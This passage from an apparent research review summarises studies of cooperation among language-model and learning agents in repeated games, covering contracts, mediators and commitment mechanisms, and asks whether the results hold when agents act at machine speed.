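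Agents cooperated much less when their partners kept changing, even though they could see how a new partner had behaved. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record. Adding information about earlier partners reduced cooperation further, although in theory it helps agents tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation if another round is likely enough and, for reputation, if agents see the longer record. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the differences in the table mainly reflect how well the agents found and used the cooperative equilibrium. For contracts and mediators, one good proposal was often enough, because the other agents could vote for it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed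 mediator, which explains why contracts did better.

The researchers also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common. Average payoffs rose to 99% of the cooperative level under repetition and to about 100% with mediators and contracts, but fell to 2% without a mechanism. Selection therefore favoured cooperative agents only when a mechanism made cooperation individually beneficial.

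Contracts also let some agents take advantage of others, so even a contract that produces cooperation may divide the benefits very unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. In the game with a common pot, Claude earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected, although its results varied a great deal.

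### Learning to make commitments

The agents in *CoopEval* could read the rules and reason about them, but those in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) started with no understanding of the game and learned by trial and error. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If they all commit, the system carries out the plan. Otherwise, they all choose freely.

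This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a conditional commitment. An agent that proposes cooperation risks nothing, because it can refuse to commit if its partner proposes to defect. If both propose cooperation, committing yields the cooperative payoff, while refusing leads back to mutual defection. But agents that never propose cooperation won't discover this. Zhu and colleagues therefore had each agent consider, while learning, how its proposals affected the other agents' willingness to commit. In some versions, the researchers also steered proposals towards plans that benefit everyone.

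The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect when there was no joint commitment. They also rejected plans in which they would cooperate while their partner defected, so a partner that always proposed to defect could not exploit them. In a game where players contribute to a common pot, one version of the method reached agreement more than 99% of the time with groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10.

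Agents that learned without any such mechanism soon settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. So did agents that could learn to pay each other under a contract, which seems to contradict the good results for contracts in *CoopEval*. This is probably because the learning agents had to find an acceptable contract by trial and error, while the language models in *CoopEval* could work out what a good contract would be and vote for another agent's proposal. Contracts may therefore be a poor choice for simple learning agents even if they suit language models.

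In another game, both agents earn nothing if they act alike. If one gives way, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. No single step can benefit both, but agents that take turns giving way each gain 0.5 per step on average. The agents learned to take turns once Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several steps at a time. So a commitment may have to last longer than one action, even when agents can renegotiate as often as they like.

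### Do these results hold at machine speed?

*CoopEval* and the study of learned commitments use games played in rounds, where the game waits until every agent has decided. Their results show how agents respond to incentives but provide little evidence about what happens when one agent moves while another is still thinking. Both studies also assume that the system enforces every agreement perfectly and at no cost.

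Agents may cooperate more at higher speeds. With an 80% chance of another round, agents interact for only five rounds on average. Two agents that have a lag of 10 seconds and expect to interact for an hour effectively have a 99.7% chance of another round. In theory, that should make repetition more effective at sustaining cooperation. The Tokyo study also found more cooperation with no delay than with a moderate one.

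But the evidence that language models respond to the chance of another round is weak. Tewolde and colleagues varied it between 70% and 90% in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that it barely affected cooperation. With their payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the chance is at least 50%, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would stop cooperating below that threshold.

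Longer interactions also give agents more chances to defect by accident. Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation, just as a false alarm does.

Fast decisions may also be more short-sighted. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, considers agents that predict only their partner's next move and choose the best response to it. These agents end up playing an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection. To sustain cooperation, agents must infer their partner's strategy and compare plans for the future. Simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B supported both predictions. If agents do this planning before every move, their reaction lag increases.

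However, models can sometimes cooperate without reasoning at length. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash earned about as much without reasoning as with it when games were repeated. An agent can also plan in advance and then choose each move by a simple rule such as tit for tat.

The results for contracts are the easiest to extend to fast agents, because agents can make the payments later. Setting up a contract still takes time. The agents in *CoopEval* had to propose a contract, vote, decide whether to sign and then choose an action. If each step takes 1.3 seconds, as GPT-6 Sol's quickest answers did in Epoch AI's test, the agents need about 5 seconds for all four before they can act. That would take 9% of a one-minute interaction but hardly any of an hour-long one, if one contract covers the whole hour.

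A mediator has to act for its members throughout the interaction, so its speed matters more. The shooting game is a rough test of this, because Wang and colleagues also let a single model see what all four characters saw and control them together. This improved the team's score when the game waited for the model to respond. But Gemini-3.1 Pro took 4.9 seconds instead of 3.2 to process everyone's information, and with 40-millisecond steps, central control helped little or not at all and sometimes made the result worse.
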